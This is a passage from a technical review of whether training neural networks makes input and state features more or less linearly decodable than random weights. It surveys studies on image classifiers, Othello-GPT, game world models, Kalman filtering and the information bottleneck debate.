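| GoogLeNet | −0.043 | 0.102 | 38 of 57 |
| VGG16 | −0.029 | 0.047 | 10 of 13 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | −0.025 | 0.057 | 28 of 49 |
| VGG16 (CIFAR-100) | −0.012 | 0.027 | 8 of 13 |
| VGG16 (CIFAR-10) | −0.011 | 0.020 | 10 of 13 |
| DenseNet121 | −0.010 | 0.060 | 62 of 120 |
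| SqueezeNet 1.1 | −0.006 | 0.141 | 14 of 24 |
| ResNet50 | −0.003 | 0.035 | 17 of 33 |
| MobileNetV2 | −0.002 | 0.034 | 26 of 52 |
| ResNet18 | +0.006 | 0.055 | 10 of 17 |
| ResNet18 (CIFAR-100) | +0.035 | 0.079 | 10 of 17 |
| ResNet18 (CIFAR-10) | +0.039 | 0.073 | 10 of 17 |

Ten of the 13 means are negative, but that count makes the result look stronger than it is. The 95% confidence interval excludes zero for at least three of the ten (AlexNet, GoogLeNet and EfficientNet-B0) and for two of the three positive ones (ResNet18 on both CIFAR collections). Spiridonov and colleagues treat effects smaller than about 0.01 as too sensitive to the choice of decoder to interpret. Four of the means are below that size, and three more are between 0.010 and 0.012. The researchers conclude that no trend is common to all the networks.

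A mean gap near zero can also come from averaging large gaps of opposite sign. In the SqueezeNet layers that only reduce the number of channels, using filters that cover a single position, trained weights recovered more of the input than random ones, with a mean gap of +0.167. In its layers with larger filters, the mean gap was −0.130. DenseNet121 showed the reverse, with mean gaps of +0.037 for the larger filters and −0.059 for the channel-reducing layers.

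Much of a layer's recoverability score depends on its shape and input rather than on its training. A layer with 128 input channels, 3×3 filters and 128 outputs compresses each patch of 1,152 numbers into 128. This loses little information if the patches vary in only a few directions, so the researchers counted how many principal components account for 98% of the variance in the patches and divided that number by the number of outputs. When this ratio was below 1, recoverability was close to 1 at any depth. In every architecture, recoverability fell as the ratio rose. Four layers of ResNet50 with the dimensions above scored 0.52, 0.85, 0.52 and 0.38, and the layer that scored 0.85 had a ratio about half as large as the others.

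Neither the trained nor the random weights are close to the best possible for reconstruction. Spiridonov and colleagues trained a layer of the same size purely to make reconstruction easy, and it did better than both in nearly every case.

### What a gap in a single layer leaves out

In the experiments with letters and shapes, Hermann and Lampinen compared a trained network with one whose weights were all random. Spiridonov and colleagues randomised only one layer and left the layers before it trained, so the trained and random versions of that layer received the same patches. The gap between the two versions therefore doesn't include information that the earlier layers had already discarded.

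In the last layer of VGG16, recoverability was 0.98 after training on CIFAR-10 and 0.75 after training on CIFAR-100. For ResNet18, the figures were 0.93 and 0.49. Averaged over all layers of VGG16, the difference between the two datasets was 0.124 with trained weights and 0.123 with random ones. So the difference came from the patches that reached each layer, which training had also shaped. A recoverability of 0.98 in the last layer means that the layer passes on nearly everything it receives, which may be only a small part of what was in the photograph.

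Negative gaps in single layers therefore can't be added up to give a figure for the whole network, and they don't show that any particular feature, such as colour, became harder to decode.

The linear decoder is another possible source of error, since trained weights might store the input in a form that only a non-linear decoder can read. To check this, Spiridonov and colleagues supplemented the linear map with a small neural network that had up to 16 times as many hidden units as the layer had outputs. They tried it on four layers in each of five networks. The gap kept its sign in 18 of the 20 cases, with a median change of 0.010 and a maximum of 0.061. This makes it less likely that the gaps are an artefact of linear decoding, but doesn't rule it out, because in the layers that compress their input heavily, recoverability was still rising with decoder size at the largest size they tried.

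Higher recoverability also doesn't always mean more information in Shannon's sense. $R^2$ mostly reflects the directions in which the patches vary a lot, whereas mutual information counts every direction distinguishable from noise. In a simplified model of four ResNet18 layers, where the information could be calculated exactly, the trained filters in three layers carried less information about the input than random filters at every noise level (206 bits against 261 in one case). Yet in two of those three, a linear decoder recovered more of the input's variance from the trained filters when the noise was low, so a positive gap can occur even when information is lost.

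Another small test, on 3×3 black-and-white patches, compared layers trained on a classification task with random ones. The linear decoder's ranking of the two matched the ranking by exact information in only 68% of cases, compared with 90% for the best possible decoder.

### Which part of the trained weights makes the difference

A trained layer differs from a random one in many ways. Spiridonov and colleagues separated some of these differences by copying a single property of the trained layer onto a random layer.

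Two of these controls use the singular value decomposition, which writes any table of weights as

$$W = U \Sigma V^{\top}.$$

The columns of $V$ are input directions, the singular values on the diagonal of $\Sigma$ set how strongly the layer passes on each one, and the columns of $U$ are the output directions it sends them to. One control keeps the trained $U$ and $V$ but takes the singular values from a random layer. A second keeps the trained singular values, known as the spectrum, but makes $U$ and $V$ random. A third copies the activation sparsity by shifting the offset of each unit in a random layer until the unit is active as often as its trained counterpart. The last copies the scale and shift that the trained layer applies after normalising its activations.

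Copying the trained singular vectors raised recoverability in all 13 networks except AlexNet and EfficientNet-B0. Copying either the spectrum or the sparsity lowered it in all 13. Copying the scale and shift lowered it in nine of the ten networks that have them.

Training probably turns the filters towards directions in which the patches vary strongly, which helps a decoder scored on variance. The trained spectrum makes decoding harder, presumably because trained layers pass on a few directions much more strongly than the rest, and the non-linearity then distorts the weak ones in ways a linear map can't undo. The overall size of the weights isn't responsible, since rescaling the copied spectrum to the size of a random one changed almost nothing in the three networks tested. A ReLU unit that outputs zero shows only that its weighted sum was not positive, so the decoder gets less information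 if training makes the activations sparser.

The effects can cancel, which helps to explain the small averages. In ResNet50 the singular vectors added 0.035, while the spectrum and the sparsity took away 0.021 and 0.022. The mean gap of the trained network was −0.003. (The three don't have to sum to the gap, because the properties can interact.)

No single property explains the gap in every network. The researchers decided in advance that a control explains a network's gap if it removes at least half of the squared gap, summed over layers, and if the gap is large enough to be worth explaining. Sparsity met this standard in AlexNet (87% removed) and SqueezeNet (79%), the scale and shift met it in DenseNet121 (87%) and EfficientNet-B0 (67%), and the trained singular vectors, with all singular values set equal, met it in MobileNetV2 (77%). No control met it in VGG16, ResNet18, ResNet50, GoogLeNet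 or the four CIFAR networks. The researchers tested up to eight controls for each network, so a few could have passed by luck. They present the successes as consistent with a mechanism rather than as proof of one.

AlexNet is the most informative case. It has the largest negative gap, the gap is negative in all five of its convolutional layers, and a random layer whose units are active as rarely as the trained ones reproduces most of the effect. It is also one of the two architectures in which Hermann and Lampinen found that non-target features became harder to decode. Nobody has run the same control on their networks, so we don't know whether sparsity caused that decline too.

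### Reconstruction error over the course of training

Comparing only the start and end of training misses any changes in between. Schneider and Prabhushankar (2023), in *Understanding and Leveraging the Learning Phases of Neural Networks*, tracked networks throughout training. They were responding to a debate, discussed in a later section, about the information bottleneck, the theory that networks first fit their data and then compress their input.

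Researchers trained VGG-11, a ten-layer ResNet and a single-layer classifier on four standard image datasets. At intervals, they paused to train a new decoder to reconstruct the image from one of the last layers. The reconstruction error stayed roughly constant for the first few steps, then fell, then rose again while classification accuracy continued to improve. This pattern was clearest in the layers nearest the output, and they did not see it in layers close to the input.

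Simple input features also seem to become harder to decode late in training. In one test, Schneider and Prabhushankar trained VGG-11 to classify CIFAR-10 images and used a linear probe to predict whether red, green or blue had the highest average value in the image. The probe's accuracy peaked partway through training, at about the time the reconstruction error was lowest, and then declined. They recommend stopping pretraining early if the network will later be used for a different task.

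But this decline is from a peak, whereas a negative training gap requires the final error to be higher than the starting error. Their claim is only about the shape of the curve and doesn't compare these two errors. Their mathematical model does allow the comparison, and in the model the error ends lower than it started.

The model has $l$ classes and a single layer of weights. Each class has its own block of input numbers, which is zero for examples of every other class. For its own examples, the block is filled with 1s if the example is weak and with a larger number $k$ if it is strong. At the start all weights are equal, so the network gives every class the same probability for every input, and a decoder can do no better than guess the average. Early in training, the probability of the correct class rises faster for strong examples than for weak ones. The output then reveals both the class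 and the strength, and the reconstruction improves. Later, both probabilities approach 1. The decoder can no longer distinguish strong examples from weak ones, so its best guess for both is the midpoint, $(k+1)/2$. (Researchers call the extreme form of this, in which all examples of a class end up with the same activations, neural collapse.)

Schneider and Prabhushankar give the starting error, and the lowest error a decoder can reach at the end, as

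$$R_{\text{start}} = \frac{l(1+k^2)-(k+1)^2}{l^2}, \qquad R_{\text{end}} = \frac{(k-1)^2}{2l}.$$

Subtracting one from the other gives

$$R_{\text{start}} - R_{\text{end}} = \frac{(k+1)^2(l-2)}{2l^2},$$

which is positive whenever there are more than two classes. With ten classes and $k = 2$, the error starts at 0.41 and ends at 0.05. (The formulas give weak and strong examples twice the weight that the description of the data implies. Correcting this changes the numbers, but the error still ends below its start.)

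This result depends on the starting weights. Equal weights make every output identical, which is the worst possible case for a decoder, whereas random weights keep different inputs distinguishable. Schneider and Prabhushankar note that reconstruction from a wide random layer is almost perfect before training. The error in such a layer could hardly fall, so a late rise would take it above its initial value. Their model explains how a classifier loses the differences between examples of the same class, but it can't predict the sign of the training gap in a network that starts from random weights.

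### Colour and texture that became easier to decode

One study of image classifiers appears to show the opposite of a negative gap. Graziani, Müller and Andrearczyk (2019), in *Interpreting Intentionally Flawed Models with Linear Probes*, trained the InceptionV3 network to sort 5,640 photographs of textures into 47 categories. They fitted linear probes for 11 measures of colour, such as the share of blue pixels, and six statistical measures of texture, such as contrast. The probes' $R^2$ rose during training, except for the share of white pixels, where it reached a high value within 50 passes through the data and then stayed level.

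On 376 images not used to fit the probes, the mean squared error in an early layer of the trained network was 0.070 for cyan and 0.21 for orange. In a network with random weights, it was 200,000 for cyan and 700,000 for orange.

An error of 200,000 means that the regression itself failed on the random network, for instance because it had too many activations for the number of examples and no limit on the size of its weights. Missing information can't explain an error that large. The share of cyan pixels lies between 0 and 1, so a probe that ignored the activations and always guessed the average would have a squared error of at most 0.25, or about 1 if the researchers had rescaled the share to unit variance. The comparison therefore gives no usable untrained baseline. The rise in $R^2$ during training is better evidence, although the same problem may have lowered the earliest scores.

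Even if the rise is real, it needn't conflict with the results on letters and shapes, because colour and texture are plausibly useful for recognising categories of texture. Graziani and colleagues also trained a network on the same photographs with every label replaced by a random one. Probes on this network had errors of 0.032 for cyan and 0.29 for orange, about the same as probes on the network trained on the correct labels. A network can fit random labels only by telling individual images apart, and any property that differs between images can help with that. Graziani and colleagues also conclude that learning colour and texture is useful even for memorising. In both of their tasks, then, the network could use the probed features, whereas the features that became harder to decode in the Trifeature experiments were mostly irrelevant to the label or redundant.

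In a separate experiment, Graziani and colleagues trained networks with six hidden layers on handwritten digits, replacing more and more of the labels with random ones, and probed for the area of each digit. Probe scores were best in the first layer, where the random labels made no difference, but the labels' effect grew with depth. Schneider and Prabhushankar also found little change near the input, and Hermann and Lampinen probed only upper layers. There is so far little sign that training makes simple features harder to decode from the early layers of an image classifier.

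## Sequence models and learned simulators: results in both directions

An image classifier can lose everything about a picture except its category, but a network that predicts what happens next in a game seems to need more information, such as where things are and which way they are moving. As one would expect, training often makes these state variables easier to decode, sometimes by a wide margin. But in some networks they are no easier to decode after training than with random weights, and in one case a state variable became harder to decode during training.

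### Flappy Bird from distance readings

In the game Flappy Bird, the player makes a bird flap to keep it in the air and guide it through gaps between pipes. Zahorodnii (2025), in *Improving World Models Using Deep Supervision with Linear Probes*, trained networks to predict this game from LIDAR readings alone. At each moment, the networks received the distances from the bird to the nearest obstacle along 180 rays.

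Zahorodnii first trained and froze an autoencoder that compresses the 180 readings into 8 numbers, from which a decoder can approximately rebuild them. An LSTM, a recurrent network that carries a hidden state from one moment to the next, takes these 8 numbers and the player's action and predicts the next 8 numbers and whether the game is about to end. Its prediction is a mixture of five Gaussian distributions, and its loss $L_{\text{pred}}$ is high when the mixture assigned low probability to what came next. The training data were 10,000 games played by an expert program that occasionally switched to random play.

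Zahorodnii then added an optional second term to the loss:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{pred}} + \lambda \sum_{k,t} \left(W_k r_t - f_{k,t}\right)^2.$$

Here $r_t$ is the LSTM's hidden state at time $t$, $f_{k,t}$ is the true value of feature $k$, and $W_k$ is a linear probe for that feature. Unlike an ordinary probe, this one trains together with the LSTM, so a positive $\lambda$ pushes the LSTM to keep the chosen features linearly readable. Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives ordinary training. The chosen features were the bird's vertical position, vertical velocity and rotation angle.

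As expected, linear probes decoded the three chosen features better with $\lambda = 64$ than with $\lambda = 0$. The other features, which presumably describe the pipes, are more relevant to the training gap. They became easier to decode than in an untrained network only with $\lambda = 64$. Ordinary training made the LSTM better at predicting the game without making these features easier to decode.

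This doesn't establish a negative gap. Zahorodnii doesn't say that ordinary training pushed decodability below the untrained baseline, or explain why decodability failed to rise. The abstract of the workshop version, *Improving World Models using Supervision with Co-Evolving Linear Probes*, mentions only that the extra term made features easier to decode. The comparison also used only four networks per setting.

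The untrained baseline may already have been high. The autoencoder's 8 numbers summarise the distances to the obstacles, and the hidden state of a random LSTM mixes the current input with recent ones, so it contains some information about velocity. If Zahorodnii randomised only the LSTM, the "untrained" network still received its input from a trained encoder.

The improvement on the other features also calls for caution. An expert player steers towards the next gap, so the bird's height is a clue to the gap's height. A probe for the pipes could have improved just because the loss made the bird's position easier to read. Hermann and Lampinen ruled out this kind of shortcut in their probes, but the Flappy Bird experiment did not control for it.

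With the extra term, prediction loss fell on both training and test games as $\lambda$ rose, up to 64, in experiments with 20 networks for each value. A network trained with the term predicted about as well as one twice its size trained without it. When Zahorodnii fed the networks their own predictions instead of input from the game, those trained with the term also drifted away from the real game more slowly, except while the bird was passing between a pair of pipes.

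So features that ordinary training had failed to make readable were probably useful for prediction. Another possibility is that the term mainly stabilized training. Of the LSTMs with 256 hidden units, 62.5% reached the 500th pass through the data without diverging when trained with the term, compared with 10% without it. For those with 128 units, the figures were 30% and 7.5%. Ordinary training was so unstable here that its results may be weak evidence about next-step prediction in general.

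### Othello and the choice of labels

The best-known case of training making a state variable easier to decode is Othello-GPT, which Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained on lists of Othello moves in *Emergent World Representations*. It is an eight-layer transformer with a vocabulary of 60 words, one for each square where a player can place a disc. They never gave it the board or the rules. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. This rate barely changed when they picked one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data, so the network had not simply memorised games.

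For each square, Li and colleagues trained a probe to predict whether it was empty, black or white. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers, from the best layer to the worst.

| Training data | Linear probe | Non-linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 26.7–28.9 | 25.4–26.4 |
| Human championship games | 23.6–24.3 | 9.4–12.8 |
| Random legal games | 20.4–23.1 | 1.7–11.3 |

A probe that always predicted "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time, so the random network clearly preserves some information. But the list of moves makes it easy to tell which squares are occupied, because a disc never leaves the board. A probe that identified every occupied square but picked colours at random would be wrong about half of that 47% of the time, or 23.5%. A probe on the random network does slightly worse. The network's activations probably reveal which squares are occupied but very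 little about whose discs are on them.

With a non-linear probe, training on random legal games cut the error in the seventh layer from 26.2% to 1.7%. With a linear probe, it cut the error by about 5 to 7 percentage points, depending on the layer. After training on championship games, even the best linear probe did no better than the blind guesser. Li and colleagues concluded that if the network represented the board, it did not do so in a simple linear form.

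The linear probes did poorly because of the labels. In *Actually Othello GPT Has a Linear Emergent World*, a forum post that led to the 2023 experiment with "mine" and "yours" labels, Neel Nanda noticed a unit in the fifth layer that seemed to detect a white disc on one square and a black disc on another on odd-numbered moves. On even-numbered moves, it seemed to detect the same pattern with the colours swapped. Othello-GPT predicts both players' moves, and the rules are the same for both. To find a legal move, it must distinguish the discs of the player about to move from the opponent's, whichever colour that player has.

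Linear probes for disc colour were almost perfect when fitted only to positions with black to move or only to positions with white to move. A probe fitted to one group also worked reasonably well on the other if its answers were reversed. Because the signal for colour reverses between the two groups, a single linear probe for colour fails when they are mixed. Nanda suggested that the earlier non-linear probes had worked by combining two linearly readable facts, whose turn it is and whose disc is on the square.

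The choice of labels could also have produced a negative gap. If black and white had been linearly decodable from the random network, the same training would have appeared to destroy information about the board. The non-linear scores make it unlikely that the board was decodable from the random network under either set of labels, because a non-linear probe that can decode whose turn it is and whose disc is on a square can also work out the disc's colour.

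Both studies also tested whether the network uses the board state encoded in its activations. Li and colleagues changed the activations until their probe decoded a different disc on one square, and the network's predictions shifted towards moves that were legal on the altered board. Nanda got a similar result simply by reversing the activations along the probe's direction, but checked only individual examples and found that the method needed some tuning.

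### Seven kinds of sequence

Othello-GPT suggests the rule that training makes a property decodable if and only if the network needs it to predict the next token. In 2026 someone tested this rule on small transformers, with 0.27 million to 13 million parameters, trained on seven kinds of sequence, and posted the results on a forum. The author relied heavily on an AI model to write the code. For two of the seven kinds, mazes and web-server logs, the author published numerical predictions before training the models, so a failed prediction could not be quietly reinterpreted afterwards.

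The table shows some of the training gaps with a non-linear probe, averaged over five runs.

| Sequence | Property | Needed for the next token? | Training gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello moves | State of each square | Yes | +0.344 |
| Music by Bach | Position of the beat in the bar | No | +0.006 |
| Path through a maze | Starting cell | No | +0.152 |
| Web-server log | Size category of the first request | No | +0.168 |
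| Web-server log | Number of large responses so far | No | +0.291 |

In the maze, the next step depends on the current cell and the goal. The author therefore predicted a gap of at most 0.10 for the starting cell, but the gap was larger. The model also did not encode distance in the maze, although it should need this distance according to the rule.

The author then proposed a weaker rule called carry-through. A transformer's attention layers can copy information from earlier tokens to later positions, and under this rule they do so for tokens in distinctive places, such as the first, whether or not the information is useful. A quantity that the model would have to compute but doesn't need should still be absent. In the test on web-server logs, the size of the first request was present, as predicted. The running count of large responses should have been absent, but it showed the largest gap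 of the three pre-registered properties.

Part of that gap arose because the count tends to rise as a session goes on, and training had made the position in the session easier to decode. The author checked this by probing at one fixed position and by removing the effect of position statistically. The gap fell to 0.22 under the stricter control, still well above the limit of 0.10.

These positive gaps for unneeded features seem to contradict the experiments on letters and coloured shapes, but the scores before training were very different. A probe for the starting cell scored only 0.05 on the untrained transformer and 0.20 on the trained one, whereas colour in the Trifeature images was decoded with 100% accuracy before training. The untrained transformer probably scores badly because its random attention weights blend all the earlier tokens together, so any one token contributes little to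 the activations at a late position.

A positive gap can also appear even if the layers did not compute the property. Models trained on routes through London, Manhattan and Boston gave gaps of 0.51 to 0.55 for a location's grid position, but much of this information was already in the vectors that the models look up for each token, where training had recorded which places tend to occur together.

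The study checked how well the maze and web-server models predicted their data overall, but not whether each predicted step was valid. The author gave carry-through only about a 40% chance of surviving the next serious attempt to refute it, and worried that it merely restates that transformers copy information between positions. The study is too small to establish a new rule, but its failed predictions are reasonable evidence against the old rule.

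### Simulators of Atari games

Agents that learn by trial and error can practise inside a learned simulator instead of in the real game. In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) probed two such simulators, IRIS and DIAMOND, on the Atari games Breakout and Pong. IRIS turns each 64×64 picture into 16 tokens and predicts the next tokens with a transformer. DIAMOND uses a diffusion model, which generates the next picture by gradually removing noise. The probes used 10,000 frames from each game, and the true positions came from the Atari's memory.

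The table gives the $R^2$ of linear probes in Breakout, using the best layer of each simulator.

| Input to the probe | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRIS | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Random model | −1.21 | −1.22 | −1.14 | −1.18 |
| Shuffled labels | −0.51 | −0.49 | −0.53 | −0.52 |

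The random model's scores can't be right as an untrained baseline, although they appear to show a very large positive training gap. A linear probe reads the paddle's position almost perfectly from the pixels, and random layers usually preserve such an easily read property. A score of −1.14 means the probe's squared error was more than twice that of always guessing the average. The error was also larger than with shuffled labels. Either the regression overfitted badly or the random model did not process the pictures normally. Zhang doesn't describe how the random model was made. Graziani and colleagues' comparison with a random network had much the same problem.

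Linear probes on the IRIS component that turns pictures into tokens already predicted the ball's horizontal position with an $R^2$ of 0.83, and probes on the best transformer layer reached 0.85. Learning to predict the next tokens therefore made that position barely easier to decode linearly. Zhang suggests that the transformer handles changes over time instead, which probes on single frames can easily miss.

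In DIAMOND, too, the probe matters as much as the network. At one of its later stages, a linear probe for the ball's horizontal position scored −0.27 in Breakout, while a non-linear probe scored 0.91. In Pong, the linear probe scored 0.95 at the same stage. Pong has no bricks and fewer objects, which may be why the ball is easier to read. Someone who used only a linear probe at only that stage would have reached opposite conclusions about the two games.

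Zhang also shifted the activations of IRIS along the probes' directions and found that larger shifts changed its predictions more, so the predictions are sensitive to those directions. Zhang measured only the size of the change, not whether the ball moved to the right place in the predicted picture.

### Early moments that become less informative

A recurrent network has a separate hidden state at each time step, and training can affect early and late states differently. Xie, Kohler-Voinov and colleagues (2024) found an example in *Multiway Multislice PHATE*, which introduces a method for visualising recurrent networks. They trained an LSTM with 20 hidden units to identify the direction of a macaque's reach from recordings of its neurons. At many points during training, they fitted a separate linear probe at each time step to predict the direction.

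The probes' accuracy on test data rose and levelled off at late time steps, but at early time steps it peaked after about 50 to 60 passes through the data and then declined. The gap between training and test accuracy widened at the same time, so the probes were increasingly picking up patterns in the early states that did not carry over to new examples. When Xie and colleagues blanked out the late part of each recording, the network's own accuracy also peaked in the middle of training and then fell.

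The label that the network was learning to report became harder to decode at some time steps, even as the network as a whole improved because its late states carried the answer more reliably. Anyone who probed only one early time step could mistake this shift for a loss throughout the network. But the decline is from a peak, as in Schneider and Prabhushankar's measurements of reconstruction error in image classifiers. Xie and colleagues don't report that decoding accuracy ended below its level at the start of training.

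### Estimates without their uncertainty

One kind of state variable describes how certain an observer should be. If a hidden quantity $z$ produces noisy observations, the posterior distribution gives the probability of each value of $z$ given those observations. Its mean is the best estimate of $z$ under squared error, and its width shows how uncertain that estimate is.

Networks that learn to output only an estimate might still encode its uncertainty. Orhan and Ma (2016), in *Efficient Probabilistic Inference in Generic Neural Networks Trained with Non-Probabilistic Feedback*, tested this with networks that combined two noisy cues. They froze a trained hidden layer and connected it to a larger network that also received a third cue. To weight the third cue properly, the larger network needed information about the reliability of the first two, which it could get only from the frozen layer.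 It performed almost optimally, so the frozen layer still contained information about uncertainty.

Kalburge and Lengyel (2025), in *When sufficiency is insufficient*, objected that a hidden layer that copied its inputs would pass the same test. They proposed a stricter standard, under which a hidden layer represents the posterior only if a probe can decode the posterior from it and can't decode the inputs. They measured how well probes, mostly non-linear, could decode the posterior and the inputs throughout training on three tasks.

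Two of the tasks used feed-forward networks whose inputs were the activities of 100 simulated neurons. In cue combination, all the neurons respond to one hidden quantity, which the network estimates. In coordinate transformation, two groups of neurons respond to two different quantities, and the network estimates their sum. In both tasks, the posterior could be decoded from the trained networks, but the inputs could also be decoded about as well as from a network that copied them.

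Training also did little to make the posterior linearly decodable. In cue combination, a linear probe can already decode it from a copy of the inputs, so training had nothing to improve. In coordinate transformation, the gap between linear and non-linear probes did not differ significantly between trained and untrained networks.

The third task required memory. The hidden quantity changes over 40 steps, and the network receives a noisy measurement of it at each step:

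$$z_t = 0.75\,z_{t-1} + \text{noise}, \qquad x_t = z_t + \text{noise}.$$

The optimal method is the Kalman filter, which updates a running estimate and relies more on new measurements when they are less noisy. Kalburge and Lengyel trained a recurrent network with 13 hidden units to estimate $z_t$ from measurements whose noise level varied between sequences and was not given to the network. The network learned to do this accurately, but during training the posterior became harder to decode, while past measurements became easier to decode. The same happened with only five hidden units, which are too few to store all the measurements that the posterior depends on.

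Among these studies, this is the clearest sign of training making a state variable harder to decode. The probe was non-linear, so a simple rearrangement of the activations is a less likely cause. In the image classifiers, by contrast, features of the input became harder to decode. One reason may be that the squared-error loss trains the network to output only the posterior's mean. The noise level helps the network compute that mean, but the loss does not require it to represent the posterior's width. Kalburge and Lengyel describe a trend over training but did not test the final networks against the random ones, so the size of any negative gap remains uncertain.

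One condition of the cue-combination task revealed more of what the network had lost. There, the network trained on weak signals and was tested on stronger ones. Early in training, a good posterior could be decoded from its hidden layer. By the end, the decoded posterior was only as good as one from a system that estimates the mean correctly but always assumes the same uncertainty.

A shorter, earlier study, *Probabilistic representations fail to emerge in task-optimized neural networks* (2025), varied the size of the initial random weights in the two feed-forward tasks. With large initial weights, training made the posterior's variance somewhat easier to decode with a linear probe. With small ones, linear probes did not consistently outperform probes on a network that copied its inputs. The size of the initial weights can therefore affect both the untrained baseline and how training changes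 decodability.

### Comparing the cases

Training improved decoding most clearly where almost nothing could be decoded from a random network. The colours of discs on an Othello board depend on a long chain of flips, which a random network doesn't compute. The starting cell of a maze is much simpler, but a random transformer has mostly lost it by late positions in the sequence. The random baseline was probably higher for Flappy Bird, because the LSTM received a compact summary of the distances to every obstacle. Some of the difference between the Flappy Bird and Othello results may therefore be unrelated to what the two networks learned.

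The tasks also differ in how much a network needs the probed features to do well. Misjudging one disc in Othello can make an illegal move look legal, so tracking the board badly raises the loss. In Flappy Bird, consecutive distance readings are usually similar, so an LSTM can predict most of the next reading by extrapolating its 8 inputs, without encoding the bird's height in a directly readable form. The Kalman filtering task required only a good estimate, whether or not a probe could recover its uncertainty. But usefulness can't explain every result. The probe term improved prediction in Flappy Bird, so the features were probably useful there too, and the web-server model encoded a running count with no apparent use.

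The Flappy Bird result also depends on a linear probe and the choice of variables, the same combination that failed to reveal the board in Othello-GPT. The bird's absolute height, for example, matters less for avoiding a collision than its height relative to the next gap. An LSTM might represent the relative height in a way that makes the absolute height hard to decode, much as Othello-GPT represents "mine" and "yours" rather than black and white. Zahorodnii used only linear probes, so the experiment can't distinguish this possibility from a failure to represent the game's state.

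## First explanation: training discards what the output does not need

The simplest explanation for a negative training gap is that the trained network no longer holds the information. If two inputs require the same output, a hidden layer can give both the same activations without raising the loss, which depends only on the output. Neither the later layers nor a probe of these activations can then tell the two inputs apart.

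### Merging two inputs to compute XOR

Take a network with two inputs, $a$ and $b$, each 0 or 1, and a hidden layer of two ReLU units. Its task is to output the XOR of $a$ and $b$. Suppose the units start out as

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a + 0.5b), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.5a + b),$$

and training changes them to

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a + b), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1).$$

| $a$ | $b$ | XOR | $(h_1, h_2)$ before | $(h_1, h_2)$ after |
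|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | (0.5, 1) | (1, 0) |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | (1, 0.5) | (1, 0) |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | (1.5, 1.5) | (2, 1) |

Before training, none of the sums is negative, so the ReLU changes nothing and a linear probe can recover $a$ exactly, as $\tfrac{4}{3}h_1 - \tfrac{2}{3}h_2$. A linear readout gets the XOR right for at most three of the four inputs, because the four points form a parallelogram and no straight line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other.

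After training, the XOR is exactly $h_1 - 2h_2$. But the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) have the same activations, even though $a$ is 0 in the first and 1 in the second. Every probe for $a$ must get one of them wrong, so the best possible accuracy drops from 100% to 75%. The $R^2$ of a linear probe drops from 1 to 0.5, and the Shannon information about $a$ drops from 1 bit to half a bit. A non-linear probe does no better than a linear one here, whereas in the earlier coin-flip example it could still work out $b$ from the trained layer.

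This merging neither raises nor lowers the loss. If the trained network had a third hidden unit, $h_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a)$, with an output weight of zero, the loss would be the same and a probe could read $a$ perfectly. Plain gradient descent would not change that unit's incoming weights, because their gradient is proportional to its output weight. So the explanation needs something that pushes a network towards merging.

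One possible cause is a shortage of units, since a layer with only two units has no room for $h_3$. Another is weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step unless the gradient of the loss offsets the shrinkage. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay of 0.0005, both common values, an unused weight falls below 1% of its starting value within 100,000 steps. The best-known proposal, however, is that randomness in training causes the network to discard information.

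### The compression phase

The information bottleneck is a theory of what a good representation keeps. Let $X$ be the input, $Y$ the correct label and $T$ the activations of a layer. The theory looks for the $T$ that minimises

$$I(X;T) - \beta\, I(T;Y),$$

where $\beta$ sets how much a bit about the label is worth. An ideal layer keeps what the input reveals about the label and drops the rest.

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, claimed that ordinary training approaches this ideal without any extra term in the loss. They trained small networks to predict a yes-or-no label from 12 binary inputs. The 4,096 equally likely input combinations carry 12 bits of information and the label needs only one, so a network could discard the other 11 and still predict the label. The hidden units used tanh, which maps every number to between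 −1 and 1. To estimate the information in a layer, they sorted each unit's activation into 30 equal bins and counted how often each combination of bins occurred.

The layers gained information about the label during the first few hundred passes through the data, then lost information about the input over the thousands of passes that followed. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby called the second part the compression phase and attributed it to the random choice of training examples at each step. They argued that once the error is small, the weights change mostly at random, and that this favours layers that hold less information about the input. They also believed that compression was largely why the networks did not overfit.

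Saxe, Bansal and colleagues disputed all of this in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2019). When they repeated the experiment with the original code, information about the input again rose and then fell. This is also a fall from a peak, so it may not amount to a negative training gap. When they replaced tanh with ReLU, information about the input rose throughout training in every ReLU layer. Larger networks trained on handwritten digits, with a different method of estimating information, showed the same contrast between tanh and ReLU.

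A single unit shows why. The unit multiplies a normally distributed random input by a weight $w$ and applies tanh, and its output is sorted into 30 bins. When $w$ is small, tanh is almost a straight line, so increasing $w$ spreads the outputs over more bins. When $w$ is very large, nearly all outputs are close to −1 or 1, so they land in the two outermost bins and the estimated information falls to about 1 bit. Training usually increases the weights, so the estimate first rises and then falls. With ReLU, half of the inputs give zero, but the outputs for the other half keep spreading over more bins as $w$ grows.

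Saxe and colleagues also trained networks on the full dataset at every step, which removes the randomness, and the tanh networks compressed just as much. Compression also didn't guarantee good results on new data, since tanh networks trained on 30% of the examples compressed but still overfitted.

The argument over these results became heated. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen recount in *Information Bottleneck* (2021) that Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied on the conference's review forum that their critics did not know how to estimate mutual information, and presented a ReLU network that showed both phases. Saxe and colleagues tried two more estimators and still found no compression phase. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reported that bins of adjustable width reveal compression in ReLU networks that fixed bins underestimate. *Information Bottleneck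 Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression* (2023) used another method and found no clear large-scale compression phase, and the number of rises and falls seemed to vary from layer to layer.

### Why the estimates disagree

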